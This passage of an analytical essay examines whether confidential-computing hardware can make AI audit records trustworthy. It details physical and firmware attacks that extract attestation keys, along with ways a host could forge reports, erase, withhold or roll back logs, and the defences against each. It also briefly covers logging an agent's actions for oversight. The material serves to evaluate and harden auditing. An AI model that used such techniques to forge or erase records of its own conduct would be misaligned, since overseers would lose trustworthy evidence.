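A physical attacker can target the connection between the processor and its memory. BadRAM, which AMD acknowledged in December 2024, uses a memory module that reports more capacity than it has. Two addresses then refer to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach memory that the processor treats as protected. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3015 undermining integrity features of SEV-SNP with memory aliasing* lists two affected generations of AMD server chips and identifies loss of integrity as the result. The attack requires physical access, administrator rights on a machine whose memory modules don't meet the standard, or control over firmware updates. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has introduced mitigations for some aspects of these attacks.

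One such defence checks for false addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM (2025) evades this check by creating false addresses after startup, using a cheap interposer, a device placed between the memory module and its slot. The attack again broke the separation of protected memory from the rest, putting both secrecy and integrity at risk. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announced no mitigation, because the attack requires access to the motherboard, which is outside the published threat model.

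WireTap, another 2025 attack, used an interposer against the server version of Intel's SGX. The same research group then extended the method to current DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, where earlier work had suggested about $170,000, and they consider the attack within reach of a hobbyist. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy. With such a key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without a TEE. On AMD's newest generation, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running inside a CVM.

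These interposer attacks all work because current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key is unchanged. Someone watching the memory traffic can see when a value recurs and use the pattern to infer a secret. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain the weaker design as a tradeoff for raising that limit to a terabyte. Large AI models need the larger memory, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by going back to the older chips.

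Intel told the researchers that it can't correct the encryption with a microcode update, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a real fix requires new hardware. It adds that the attacker has to install a device in the machine, so servers in well-guarded data centres are harder targets. Some operators of blockchain services now check that a TEE is in such a data centre, or accept only particular processors that they know are in safe places.

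Chip makers may issue fixes for physical attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how someone with physical access can run code on the chip's security processor, which signs the attestation reports. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but issued updates for all its SEV-SNP server generations, starting in November 2025.

### Forged reports from an older AMD chip

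Shen and Qin achieved a result similar to TEE.fail's without physical tampering. They attacked the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), the first AMD chips with SEV-SNP.

To give each firmware version its own signing key, the chip starts from a root secret and hashes it repeatedly, with more rounds for lower version numbers. In simplified form, if $s_v$ is the secret for version $v$:

$$s_{255} = \text{root secret}, \qquad s_{v-1} = \mathrm{Hash}(s_v)$$

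Version 10 receives $s_{10}$ and can hash it to get $s_9$, but nobody can reverse the hash to get $s_{11}$. An attacker who breaks into version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11, and an auditor who accepts only version 11 or later is safe. This protection fails if the attacker obtains the root secret, because every other secret can be calculated from it.

Shen and Qin obtained the chip's root secret. They first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then found that the chip protected the secret against reading but not properly against writing. They could then produce valid reports for any firmware version. The attack requires full control of the machine's software and firmware, which every host has.

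AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that firmware from 2021 onwards prevents. AMD told the researchers that it saw no need to act on the second step because that step depends on the first. This answer is weak when the host is the attacker, because the chip's built-in start-up code can't be changed and still accepts the old firmware. A host can therefore reinstall that firmware, extract the secret and then sign reports that name the newest version. An auditor can respond by refusing all Milan chips, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

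In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) built a mathematical model of the commands that software can send to the security processor. They proved that many of the intended properties hold, but they also found a design weakness that would let a cloud company convince an outsider that a CVM is running on up-to-date firmware when it isn't. They did not try this on real hardware, and they proposed small changes to the design that would reveal the deception.

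### Graphics processors

A confidential GPU still depends on the CPU next to it, so it doesn't remove the problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, lists this dependence as a structural limit of Nvidia's H100, which needs the CPU's TDX or SEV-SNP to secure the whole system.

After subverting TDX attestation, Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. Their AI workloads then passed Nvidia's checks while running with no TEE protection. Omega puts a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's report as a safeguard, but this wouldn't stop the attack, because someone with a stolen CPU key can sign any hash.

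Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation extends protection to groups of GPUs, which an audit of a very large model would need. On the earlier generation, a customer had to take every GPU attached to a machine. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of how fast models run on this hardware, a Blackwell B300 machine can give separate customers protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs over a shared network. The host still runs the software that controls this network. A customer can verify that each GPU is in confidential mode and that the network looks healthy from inside the CVM.

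### What a leaked key does to an audit record

Suppose the developer owns the machine and has extracted an attestation key. The developer writes false transcripts that show 3 failures instead of 37, computes a new hash $d$ over them and the auditor's original challenge, and uses the key to sign a report that contains the correct launch digest. The certificate chain leads to the processor maker's root certificate, the digest matches the public program, and the transcripts match the hash. A reader who has only this record can't tell that it is false.

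The developer could also cheat before the test by sending the auditor a forged report containing the developer's own public key. The auditor would encrypt the secret questions to that key, and the developer could then read them and run any program in place of the agreed one.

A leaked key also casts doubt on genuine records. If a regulator produces the real record with 37 failures, the developer can claim that somebody else forged it, since such keys are known to have leaked. Neither side can then settle the dispute with the signature alone.

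An independent date helps with this, but it has to come from outside the machine, because anyone who can forge the report can also write any date into it. On the day of the test, the auditor could give $d$ to someone the host doesn't control, who records when it arrived. Suppose the auditor did this in March 2026 and the developer extracted the key in 2027, after an accident gave it a reason to. The developer could still forge a record, but couldn't get a March 2026 date for it. If two conflicting records turned up, the reader would have good grounds to believe the one dated March 2026.

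A date doesn't help if the developer already had the key on the day of the audit, and the reader can't reliably tell when the key was extracted. A second signature, made by the auditor with a key kept on the auditor's own equipment, partly solves this because the developer couldn't substitute a different result without also forging that signature. But if the developer ran a different program from the beginning, the auditor would unknowingly sign a false result.

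### Does the host need the manufacturer's help?

Defenders of confidential computing reply that a host can't do any of this alone. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees. They add that the manufacturer's closed firmware is identical for every customer, so a host can't tailor it to one victim. They attach the condition that the chip's secrets stay secret.

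After the recent attacks, the reply depends mostly on that condition. The TEE.fail team got Intel attestation keys without Intel's cooperation, and Shen and Qin didn't need AMD's. It would be more accurate to reply that the host has to collude with the manufacturer, mount a physical attack or exploit a flaw that still works on its machines.

This protection is still a substantial obstacle for a cloud company that gains nothing from a better score for its customer. The company could lose much of its business if anyone caught it attaching probes to customers' servers. A single dishonest administrator would usually also need physical access, which data centres restrict. ANSSI's warning about hostile administrators still applies because some attacks need only software, but an up-to-date, well-hardened CVM leaves them far fewer options than an ordinary virtual machine would.

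The reply is much weaker when the developer is the host. The developer cares about the score, owns the building, and can spend months preparing the machine before the auditor arrives. The $1,000 cost is negligible compared with that of training a large model. Checking the machine's location doesn't help, because the machine is where the developer says it is. Chuang and colleagues tested a comparable case on BuilderNet, a blockchain service that relies on TDX to keep its operators honest, and found that a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from them undetected. Attestation from a developer's own machine does rule out casual tampering, and deliberate tampering would need skilled staff who might later talk, but the attestation is still weak evidence if the developer is set on cheating.

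Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on chips from several makers. This adds less protection here than it seems to, because Intel's and AMD's server chips share the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploits. A developer with the equipment to attack one could probably attack both.

Moving the test to the auditor's premises reverses the problem, because the auditor could then attack the machine to steal the weights. A machine held by a third party suits both sides better if neither has handled it and both can inspect it.

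## What can the host still do to a record it cannot read or alter?

If the chip is sound, its keys have not leaked, and none of the other attacks in the previous section takes place, the host cannot read the auditor's transcripts or change a score undetected. It can still switch off the machine or delete the encrypted record, and the designers of confidential computing deliberately offer no guarantee against either.

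### Availability in the designers' own documents

In their threat model for the Linux kernel, Reshetova and Bilbao state that the host keeps full control over the guest virtual machine's resources, such as processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can deny them at any time. They therefore put denial of service by the host out of scope. The host also creates, pauses and destroys the guest, and the kernel developers aim only to stop it from using those operations to get into the guest's kernel.

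ANSSI calls it obvious that someone who controls the host can shut down the whole system or a single virtual machine. Using a CVM does not prevent this. ANSSI advises customers to consider this risk when choosing a cloud provider, whether or not their workload is confidential.

AMD takes the same position, but its documents are easy to misread. AMD (2020), the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, says that all versions of SEV support a level of availability, but this is availability for the hypervisor. A guest can't stop the hypervisor from taking back the processor or make the physical machine unusable, and the hypervisor can terminate any guest without its cooperation. No SEV threat model covers availability for the guest, such as a guaranteed minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor can always choose never to run the guest. A tick for "availability" on a comparison sheet may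 therefore mean that the host is guaranteed the ability to end an audit. A later AMD talk, *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021), is clearer and lists availability first among the things the technology does not protect.

Academic designs also exclude denial of service from their protections. *Sanctorum* (Lebedev, Hogan and colleagues, 2018) describes a small piece of trusted software for running enclaves and calls denial of service impossible to defend against in its setting. The untrusted operating system can interrupt an enclave at any time and then destroy it. The trusted software wipes the enclave's memory before anyone reuses it, which protects the enclave's secrets but also makes any unsaved record unrecoverable.

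### What the host can do, and what people see

| What the host does | What the auditor or a later reader sees | An innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the CVM | The connection drops, and anything held only in memory is gone | A crash or a power failure |
| Gives the CVM too little processor time or memory | The test crawls or runs past its time limit | A busy machine |
| Cuts the CVM's network | Requests time out | A faulty router |
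| Deletes the file | "Not found" | A mistyped file name |
| Corrupts the file | The software reports a failed check and shows no data | A worn-out disk |
| Keeps the file but returns nothing | "Not found", or no answer | An expired account |
| Delays its answer | The record arrives after the hearing | A backlog |
| Serves some readers only | The auditor gets the file and the regulator gets an error | A mistake in the access settings |
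| Refuses the decryption key | The encrypted file arrives, but nobody can open it | An outage at the key service |
| Retires the machine to which the record is sealed | The same program on a new machine can't open the file | Routine replacement of old servers |

None of these actions requires breaking encryption, and data centres do most of them every day for legitimate reasons. A host that wants to get rid of a record can therefore choose a method that looks like an accident.

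### Interference during the test

A CVM's memory key is temporary, so stopping the CVM destroys everything the program hasn't yet saved. If the audit program writes its transcripts only at the end, stopping the CVM at conversation 499 destroys all 499. Saving after each conversation is better, but the host supplies the disk and can report a write as finished, then throw the data away. Reading the file back shows only that the host still had it at that moment.

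Slowing the program down is harder to prove than stopping it. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026), a paper on protected programs that need to react quickly, describes how a hostile operating system can subtly delay a program's responses by taking longer to supply the memory it requests. The 500 answers in the audit would take about 19 hours on the Cambridge team's processor-only set-up. If the host halved the available processor time, the test would need about 38 hours, and a machine booked for 24 would shut down before it finished. The program can't always measure the delay itself, because the host may supply a false clock, which Reshetova and Bilbao list among the threats to a CVM.

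The host can also stall a program by not replying to it. Software that asks to read a file or send a message usually pauses until it gets a reply. Habeeb and Chen point out that this lets whoever provides the service decide when the program continues. A carefully written audit program would set a time limit on each request, so that it could at least record that a save had failed. But the host controls the disk and the network, so it could stop that record from being saved or sent too.

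### Interference with the stored record

Encryption with integrity checks makes a stored record more fragile in one respect. One flipped bit in an ordinary text file spoils a single letter, but in a file with an authentication tag it makes the software reject the data. AMD's white paper sets the same rule for a CVM's memory, where the guest must read the value it last wrote or get an error. The rule prevents a reader from believing a false score, but it also means that any damage the host does results in lost data.

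If the software puts a separate tag on every 4 kilobytes of a file, one flipped bit makes about a page of transcript unusable, but if a single tag covers the whole file, the whole file is lost. Many encrypted disks also keep the disk key, itself encrypted, in a small header. Unless someone has a copy of that header, the host can make every file on the disk unreadable by overwriting the header alone, even if the disk holds terabytes.

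A reader who has the key could override the failed check and read the damaged text anyway. In some common forms of encryption, flipping one bit of ciphertext changes only one bit of the text, so nearly all of it would be legible. But these forms also let an attacker who knows the file's layout choose which bits to flip and turn the 37 into a 07, so the text might help an investigator but would no longer be good evidence.

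The signed attestation report can also lose its value if other files are missing. To check the chip's signature, a reader has to recompute the combined hash $d$ from the scores, the challenge and all four component hashes.

- If the host destroys the transcripts but their 32-byte hash survives, the reader can still confirm the 37 failures, though not see the conversations behind them.
- If that hash is gone too, the reader can't recompute $d$. The number 37 may still be written down somewhere, but the signature no longer supports it.
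- If only the scores are missing, and they consist of one failure count in a known format, the reader can recover them by trying all 501 possibilities until one gives $d$.

The host can also serve records to some readers and withhold them from others. Encryption hides a file's contents, but the host still handles the login and the network connection, so it generally knows who is asking. It could answer the auditor's monthly checks for two years and then return an error to the regulator. The auditor's successful checks therefore don't show that the host will serve anyone else.

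### Interference with the key

If the cloud company runs the key service, it can make the record unreadable by refusing the key. ANSSI notes that if a separate company runs it, an outage at the cloud company, at the key company or on the link between them would stop everything. If each of the three works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work at once 99.7% of the time, which means about 26 hours of outage a year instead of about 9 for one alone. A reader could wait for a day's outage to end, but waiting would not help if the key company closed or the host blocked the link on purpose.

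The host can block the key in a less visible way, because the key service releases it only after receiving an attestation report. On SEV-SNP, the guest's request for a report goes to the security processor through the hypervisor. Singh lists this request among the calls a guest makes to the hypervisor, and the host's management commands include one that limits the rate of guest requests. If the host doesn't pass the request on, the CVM can't get a report, and an honest key service won't release the key. A routine update can also block the key. If the cloud company changes the firmware it loads into each CVM, the launch digest changes, and the key service will refuse the new digest until someone approves it.

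Binding the key to a single machine avoids the key service but makes the record depend on that machine. Scopelliti, Pouyanrad and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs*, use keys of this kind on Arm's TrustZone, a TEE common in phones and small devices:

$$k_{\text{vendor}} = \mathrm{Hash}(\text{chip secret} \,\|\, \text{vendor ID}), \qquad k_{\text{program}} = \mathrm{Hash}(k_{\text{vendor}} \,\|\, \text{program hash})$$

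The chip secret is different on every device, so the same program from the same vendor gets a different key on each one. If someone encrypted an audit record with $k_{\text{program}}$ and the host then scrapped the device, no other device could compute the key needed to decrypt the record, even though the host never touched the record itself.

### Does it help that the host can't read the record?

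Encryption limits how selectively a host can delete records. A cloud company that stores twenty encrypted audit records can see their sizes, dates and owners, but not which ones contain bad scores. It would have to delete records without knowing what they contain, and customers with good scores would complain.

The limit is weaker when the developer is the host, because the developer normally learns the score. If the program reveals the score before the record has left the developer's machines, the developer can release the records of good results and stop the program when results are bad. To prevent this, the program can withhold the score until it receives a receipt signed with the auditor's key. The developer then has to decide whether to release the record or stop the test before it knows the score. But a developer usually has a good idea of how its own model will do, and one that expects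 37 failures may prefer to have no record.

### Why availability needs someone to act

The receipt works because a program in a TEE can refuse to do something, but the program has no other way to put pressure on the host. Refusal can protect confidentiality and integrity, because a program that releases nothing cannot leak data, and a reader who rejects every doubtful file never accepts a forgery. Trask and colleagues describe the guarantees of an enclave as privacy and veracity, and switching the enclave off violates neither. Lebedev and colleagues state that an enclave loses no integrity or confidentiality when the operating system destroys it.

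Availability differs from confidentiality and integrity because it requires something to happen. Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a safety property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. A system can satisfy a safety property by halting, but it can satisfy a liveness property only if it keeps running, which requires electricity, working storage and a connection to the person requesting the record.

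A short argument shows why better cryptography inside the TEE can't fill the gap. Let $P$ be the program in the TEE, and let $R(m)$ be what the reader ends up with after receiving the messages $m$. Every message from $P$ passes through the host. If the host delivers nothing, the reader ends up with

$$R(\varnothing)$$

and $P$ doesn't appear in that expression. The result is the same whether the program is excellent or useless, and whether the chip is sound or broken. So no choice of $P$ can guarantee that the reader gets the record.

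The argument that a host can withhold a record assumes that the auditor doesn't already have a copy and can get one only through the host, so it fails if another company stores one. Even a host that can withhold records may choose not to, and most hosts deliver their customers' data because they want to keep their customers. The argument shows only that an auditor without a copy needs the cooperation of somebody who has one and a working connection.

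### Could hardware guarantee resources?

A chip could at least stop the hypervisor from starving a guest while the power is on. Linux developers argued about this in January 2023, after Reshetova of Intel sent the kernel threat model to their mailing list. Bilbao (2023), in *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing*, quotes her exchange with Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat and adds his own comment.

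Tsirkin wrote that cloud companies need to control how much of a machine each customer uses, but don't need to be able to deny service. The threat model treats these powers as one, and he wrote that present hardware can't provide one without the other. He also objected to treating denial of service as a lesser problem than leaked data, because for many users it is the greater one.

Reshetova replied that the limitation was a design decision. Chip makers could add guarantees if anyone required them, but she knew of no cloud company that would accept hardware that took away its control over load balancing and resource use. In her view, being able to control resources means being able to deny them, and everyone in the cloud business accepts this. Bilbao, then at AMD, would not rule out availability guarantees in the future. He wrote that he would certainly like them as a client, and hinted that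 they might also be good for business.

Tsirkin's distinction seems right for processor time. A chip could in principle enforce a lease that gives a CVM eight cores for 24 hours and prevents the hypervisor from taking them back early. The cloud company could still decide how many leases to sell. But it could no longer stop a customer who turned out to be running an attack, an ability that AMD and Lebedev and colleagues both take care to preserve. Reshetova's argument is stronger for everything outside the processor, because a lease enforced by a chip can't keep the building's power on or make a network company carry a message.

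### Processors that do guarantee running time

By contrast, small processors in vehicles and industrial machines need to run critical code on time, such as the code that shuts a valve, even if an attacker has taken over the rest of the software. Researchers have built hardware that ensures this.

The simplest version protects one function. *GAROTA* (2021) guarantees that a small chip will eventually run a function chosen in advance, whatever the other software does. *ACFA* (2023), a paper on auditing such devices, gives the example of an alarm that must sound when the temperature passes a threshold. The hardware starts the alarm function when that happens and restarts it if the run fails. No other software can change the function's working memory while it runs.

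Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2021) extended the guarantee to several enclaves that don't trust one another. Their system, Aion, is based on Sancus, a research TEE for a 16-bit processor. An enclave that can block interrupts indefinitely could monopolize the processor, but if other software can interrupt it at any moment, it may never finish. Aion adds a hardware monitor that limits how long any program can run without interruption. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms' *sancus-riot* page, the scheduler and its timer run inside an enclave, where infected software can't change the schedule. The scheduler can meet strict deadlines for a limited number of enclaves, even if an attacker can run any code on the device.

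According to the same description, Aion's operating system is severely reduced in its capabilities. *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution*, Alder's doctoral thesis (Alder, Piessens and colleagues, 2023), presents the work as a first step on lightweight hardware. Sancus also has no permanent storage, as Scopelliti and colleagues note, so an enclave on it could be guaranteed processor time and still have nowhere to keep a record.

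Habeeb and Chen's system, Ringmaster, comes closer to what an audit program would need. It runs protected programs on a small trusted kernel in TrustZone, and that kernel controls when Linux runs. The programs can still use Linux for files and networking, but they put their requests in a shared queue and continue without waiting for replies. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the protected programs had 0–3% lower throughput than unprotected ones. The team also built a drone whose flight controller keeps it stable when Linux cuts off network service.

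Habeeb and Chen define timeliness for a protected program that must send a valid message to a device within a time $T$, when an attacker holds the message. If the attacker hands it over before $T/2$, the program must send it on in time. Otherwise, the program sends a backup message of its own. This works for a drone, which can hover or land by itself while it has no instructions, but an audit program has no backup for a missing transcript. On Ringmaster, the audit program would get through all 500 conversations, but Linux could still block the results from being stored or sent. Habeeb and Chen leave it to each application to handle that.

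Ringmaster also assumes that the attacker has no physical access and that power and clock speed are under separate control. A cloud company, or a developer with its own data centre, has physical access and controls both power and clock speed. Intel's SGX doesn't meet Ringmaster's hardware requirements, because it leaves devices and interrupts to the ordinary operating system. Habeeb and Chen struggled to find real examples of TEEs that ensure availability, even on the small devices where these guarantees make most sense.

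### Two large losses without an attacker

A host can also delete data by accident. In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a large part of its systems on Google Cloud, and members couldn't see their accounts for about a week. According to Google, its staff had left a setting blank when they created UniSuper's private cloud a year earlier. The software defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because the warnings applied only to deletions that a customer had requested. The private cloud ran in two zones, and the deletion removed it from both. UniSuper recovered with the help of third-party backup software and backups in a separate Google storage service, which the deletion hadn't affected.

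On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon, and more than 600 government systems went offline. The fire destroyed G-Drive, an online storage service where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes, and officials said it had no outside backup because it was too large. Some ministries had told staff to save their work there instead of on their own computers, so often no other copy existed.

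Confidential computing would have made no difference in either case, since Google's software would still have deleted an encrypted disk and the fire would still have burned one. In South Korea, formally approved documents were also stored in a separate system and could be recovered from it, but many of the working files behind them were lost. A similar loss in the audit would leave the regulator with the figure of 37 failures and none of the conversations.

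## Can the host pass off an old copy as the current one?

An error message would alert a reader that something is wrong, but the host can instead return an outdated copy of the record. This copy still passes the encryption checks because it is genuine. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollback attack as one that changes what a program reads from disk so that it sees only the earlier part of what it wrote.

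A running program can detect an old copy by keeping hashes of its latest data in the TEE's protected memory and comparing them with what the disk returns. The host therefore crashes the CVM, which clears that memory, and restores the old disk before restarting it. The restarted program must rely on the disk alone. Chu and colleagues point out that the program can't distinguish this rollback from an ordinary crash, which can also lose the last few writes. Attestation doesn't prevent the attack, because the restarted program is the correct one and the key service will release the disk key to it.

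### A log restored to entry 900

Suppose the audit program writes two log entries for each of its 500 conversations, one with the transcript and one with the grade. The host copies the disk at entry 900, as a cloud company might for a routine backup. After entry 1,000, it crashes the CVM and restores the old copy, which erases the last 50 conversations from the log. If 9 of the 37 failures were among them, the log now shows 28 failures in 450 conversations.

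CVM-Store, the storage system from Sommer and colleagues, uses a log format that makes missing and reordered entries detectable. Each encrypted entry contains its own number and the previous entry's number, and a header stores the entry count and the first and last entry numbers. On the restored disk, the checks would give the following results.

| Check after the restart | Result |
|---|---|
| Encryption tag on each entry | Valid |
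| Each entry's link to the one before it | Consistent from 1 to 900 |
| Entry count and last number in the header | 900, which matches |
| Attestation of the program | Correct |
| Counter kept on another machine | 1,000, which doesn't match |

If the host had deleted the last 100 entries and left the header alone, the header check would have failed. Restoring the whole disk brings back the old header too, so the check passes and only the outside counter reveals the problem. The counter shows that 100 entries are missing but not what they contained.

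A rollback can also let someone repeat an action that a program is supposed to limit. Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who restores an earlier copy of the disk after every few guesses can keep guessing indefinitely. A developer who owns the machine could do the same to an audit program that allows one official run and records that run on disk. The developer could look at the score, restore the copy of the disk from before the test, and repeat the test until chance produced a better score.

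### Counters that only go up

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that a program can raise but nobody can lower. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how most systems use one. The program hashes everything it wants to protect into a single digest $D$, joins it to the counter value $c$ and signs the result:

$$\text{seal} = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathrm{Hash}(D \,\|\, c))$$

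The program can store the seal on the host's disk with the data. When it reads the data back, it checks the signature, compares $c$ with the counter's current value and checks the data against $D$. An old copy has a valid signature, but it fails the comparison because the signed number is out of date, and the host can't sign the new one.

Saving the data and raising the counter are separate steps, so the host can crash the machine between them. If the program raises the counter first, a crash leaves the disk one step behind the counter, and the latest saved data looks stale. If it saves first, the disk may hold an unfinished state with a number that the counter hasn't reached yet. An attacker could crash the machine repeatedly to get such a state accepted. Burke and colleagues save first and adopt a remedy from an earlier system called Ariadne, which raises the counter by two after every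 crash. If the counter stood at 1,000, it moves to 1,002, so a state numbered 1,001 can never become current.

Early versions of Intel's SGX came with monotonic counters, though not in the processor itself. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's support forum, an Intel representative said that the processor does not directly protect against rollback. Programs could instead rely on a counter in the Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel's chipsets.

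These counters were slow, and their memory could take only a limited number of writes. Sommer and colleagues cite earlier work that put each update at 60 to 250 milliseconds and found that the counters wore out within days. That speed allows between 4 and 16 updates a second, which is far too few for a busy database but more than enough for the audit, which finishes a conversation about every two and a quarter minutes at the speed of the Cambridge prototype. At 250 milliseconds an update, all 1,000 entries would take about four minutes of counter use.

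CVMs on AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX have no such counter, which would need permanent memory that the host can't rewrite. A counter fixed in one server also wouldn't help much if the CVM restarts on another. AMD offers a protected clock, but Sommer and colleagues say it can't replace a counter. A clock shows when the program restarted, but not how many entries it had written before then.

### Keeping the count on other machines

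The count therefore has to be kept somewhere else, such as in a counter service. But that service is also a program that may crash, and if it saves the count on its own disk, whoever controls that disk can restore an old value.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having several SGX machines help one another, so that no machine has to keep track of its own state alone. In its model, the only way to defeat the protection is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. A cloud company could do that if it owned all the machines, but not if the auditor ran one of them.

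The program's own users can also keep track of its latest state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes a system called LCM that works this way. It tells a user when a set number of the others, typically a majority, have acknowledged an operation. It needs no trusted counter, so a program can move to a different machine and still detect a rollback. An SGX-protected data store ran with LCM at 72–98% of its speed without it. In the audit, the auditor's own computer would keep a record of how far the log had got.

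Angel and colleagues presented Nimble, a service for cloud applications, in 2023. As Chu and colleagues describe it, an application sends each change to a coordinator, which saves it on ordinary untrusted storage, passes it to three "endorsers" running in TEEs and then replies to the application. Nimble signs each log entry so that outsiders can verify it, which would suit a regulator who wasn't at the test.

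Programmers have to rewrite an application before it can use Nimble. Adapting HDFS, a widely used system for storing very large files, took three person-months. The adapted version sent its updates in batches of 100 to save time. Until a batch is complete, the host can roll back writes that the application treats as safe. If each write adds one log entry, a batch could cover up to 100 entries, as many as the host removed in the example.

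### How much can the host still erase?

CVM-Store also works in batches, but lets its users choose the batch size. The program numbers every operation itself, which takes almost no time, and sends only the latest number to an outside counter service at the end of each period, called an epoch. After a restart, it compares the disk with the service's number before opening the data. If the host restores anything older than the last confirmed epoch, the program refuses to use it.

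Whatever the program wrote after that epoch is still at risk. Sommer and colleagues tested epochs of up to 281 milliseconds. If an AI agent's log grows by 200 entries a second, the number exposed is at most

$$200 \times 0.281 \approx 56$$

This assumes the blocking mode, in which the program makes no further changes until the service has confirmed the last epoch. In the faster non-blocking mode, the program keeps making changes while it waits, and a crash can lose two epochs, or about 112 entries. The lost entries can't reappear later as stale data, but nobody can recover them from CVM-Store. An operator can also choose an epoch longer than 281 milliseconds. A one-second epoch would put 200 entries at risk, or 400 in non-blocking mode.

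The reason for accepting any loss is the time spent waiting for the counter service. Sommer and colleagues simulated the service with a delay of 5 milliseconds. If the program waited that long after each of 200 entries, it would spend the whole second waiting. For an epoch of length $w$, a time $D$ to write the log's index and a delay $r$ to reach the service, they estimate that blocking mode keeps roughly this share of normal speed:

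$$\frac{w}{w + D + r}$$

With 281 milliseconds, 5 milliseconds and a very small $D$, that is about 98%. In their tests on large files and logs, the slowdown was about 2.5% with the longest epochs and 8–10% when the program contacted the service after every operation. A real service could be slower, since they report that existing ones take 1 to 76 milliseconds per update.

Losing fifty-six entries can matter because the host chooses when to cut the power. If an agent makes a forbidden payment, the operator could stop the machine within the same quarter of a second, and the log would end just before the payment. CVM-Store lets a program close an epoch at any time, so a supervising program like Omega's could log the request, wait for the counter service to confirm it, and only then allow the payment. To keep the request out of the log, the host would have to stop the payment as well. The outcome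 of the payment could still go unrecorded.

The audit program doesn't need this compromise, because it produces two entries every couple of minutes and can confirm each one separately with almost no overhead.

All of this depends on the counter service, which Sommer and colleagues assume to be trustworthy and correct. If the host ran the service, it could reset the counter to match an old copy of the log. If the service shut down before the two years were up, CVM-Store would have nothing to compare the log with. A reader who still had the disk key could decrypt the entries by other means, but couldn't tell whether there had once been more.

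### Detecting a rollback and recovering from one

A counter tells the program to reject the old log but doesn't bring back the missing entries. Chu and colleagues separate these two achievements.

- **Rollback detection** means that the program always notices the attack and never runs on stale data. It may have lost data for good and be unable to continue.
- **Rollback resistance** means that the program also recovers to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash, with no attack.

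If a program can only detect rollbacks, the host can still use one to cause a denial of service. In the example, the program would find 900 entries when the counter is at 1,000, and stop. The auditor wouldn't mistake 28 failures for the full result, but would still have lost 50 conversations. CVM-Store only detects rollbacks, as do ROTE's counters on their own. Resisting a rollback requires a copy of the data on another machine, since a transcript can't be reconstructed from a hash or a counter.

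Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine, which provides rollback resistance for unmodified programs. It runs in the CVM's Linux kernel, below the file system, and copies everything the program writes to one or more backup machines that also run in TEEs. Waiting for the backups after every write would be very slow. But programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash, usually with a command called fsync, as a database does before it confirms a transaction. Rollbaccine waits for the backups only on those writes and sends the rest in the background.

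It keeps hashes of the disk's contents in protected memory on each machine. After a crash, the restarted machine gets the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, checks its whole disk against them and replaces every part that doesn't match. In the example, the machine would restore entries 901 to 1,000 from the backup.

The host might also fake a crash, start a replacement machine while the original keeps running, and choose which of the two each visitor reaches. To prevent this, the customer or a trusted service gives every restarted machine a new identity, and the other machines stop accepting messages sent under the old identity.

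Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine with one backup on Microsoft's cloud, using machines with AMD SEV-SNP. They compared it with an unprotected local disk.

| Workload | Effect of Rollbaccine |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, a common database | 15% lower throughput, 19% longer delays |
| HDFS | At most 5% lower throughput |
| Simulated web server | Little difference |
| Simulated mail server | 71% lower throughput, delays 2.7 times as long |

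The mail server performed badly because it forces data to disk every four operations and has to wait for the backup each time. A log that forces every entry to disk behaves similarly, which could be a problem for an agent writing hundreds of entries a second, but not for the audit.

The team also overwrote the first 100 megabytes of a 600-gigabyte disk to simulate an attack. Rollbaccine repaired the disk in under seven minutes, and spent nearly all of that time checking it. Restarting the machine took another one to eleven minutes, depending on how Microsoft's cloud handled the restart. Rollbaccine passed all 577 tests of whether the file system stayed consistent after a crash.

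On write-heavy work, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble when Nimble confirmed every write separately instead of in batches. Chu and colleagues consider this the fair comparison because batches of 100 leave confirmed writes exposed, but the gap would be smaller for anyone who accepted that exposure. One advantage of Nimble is that it can detect rollbacks in an existing cloud storage service without the cloud company's cooperation, whereas the company itself would have to install Rollbaccine underneath the service.

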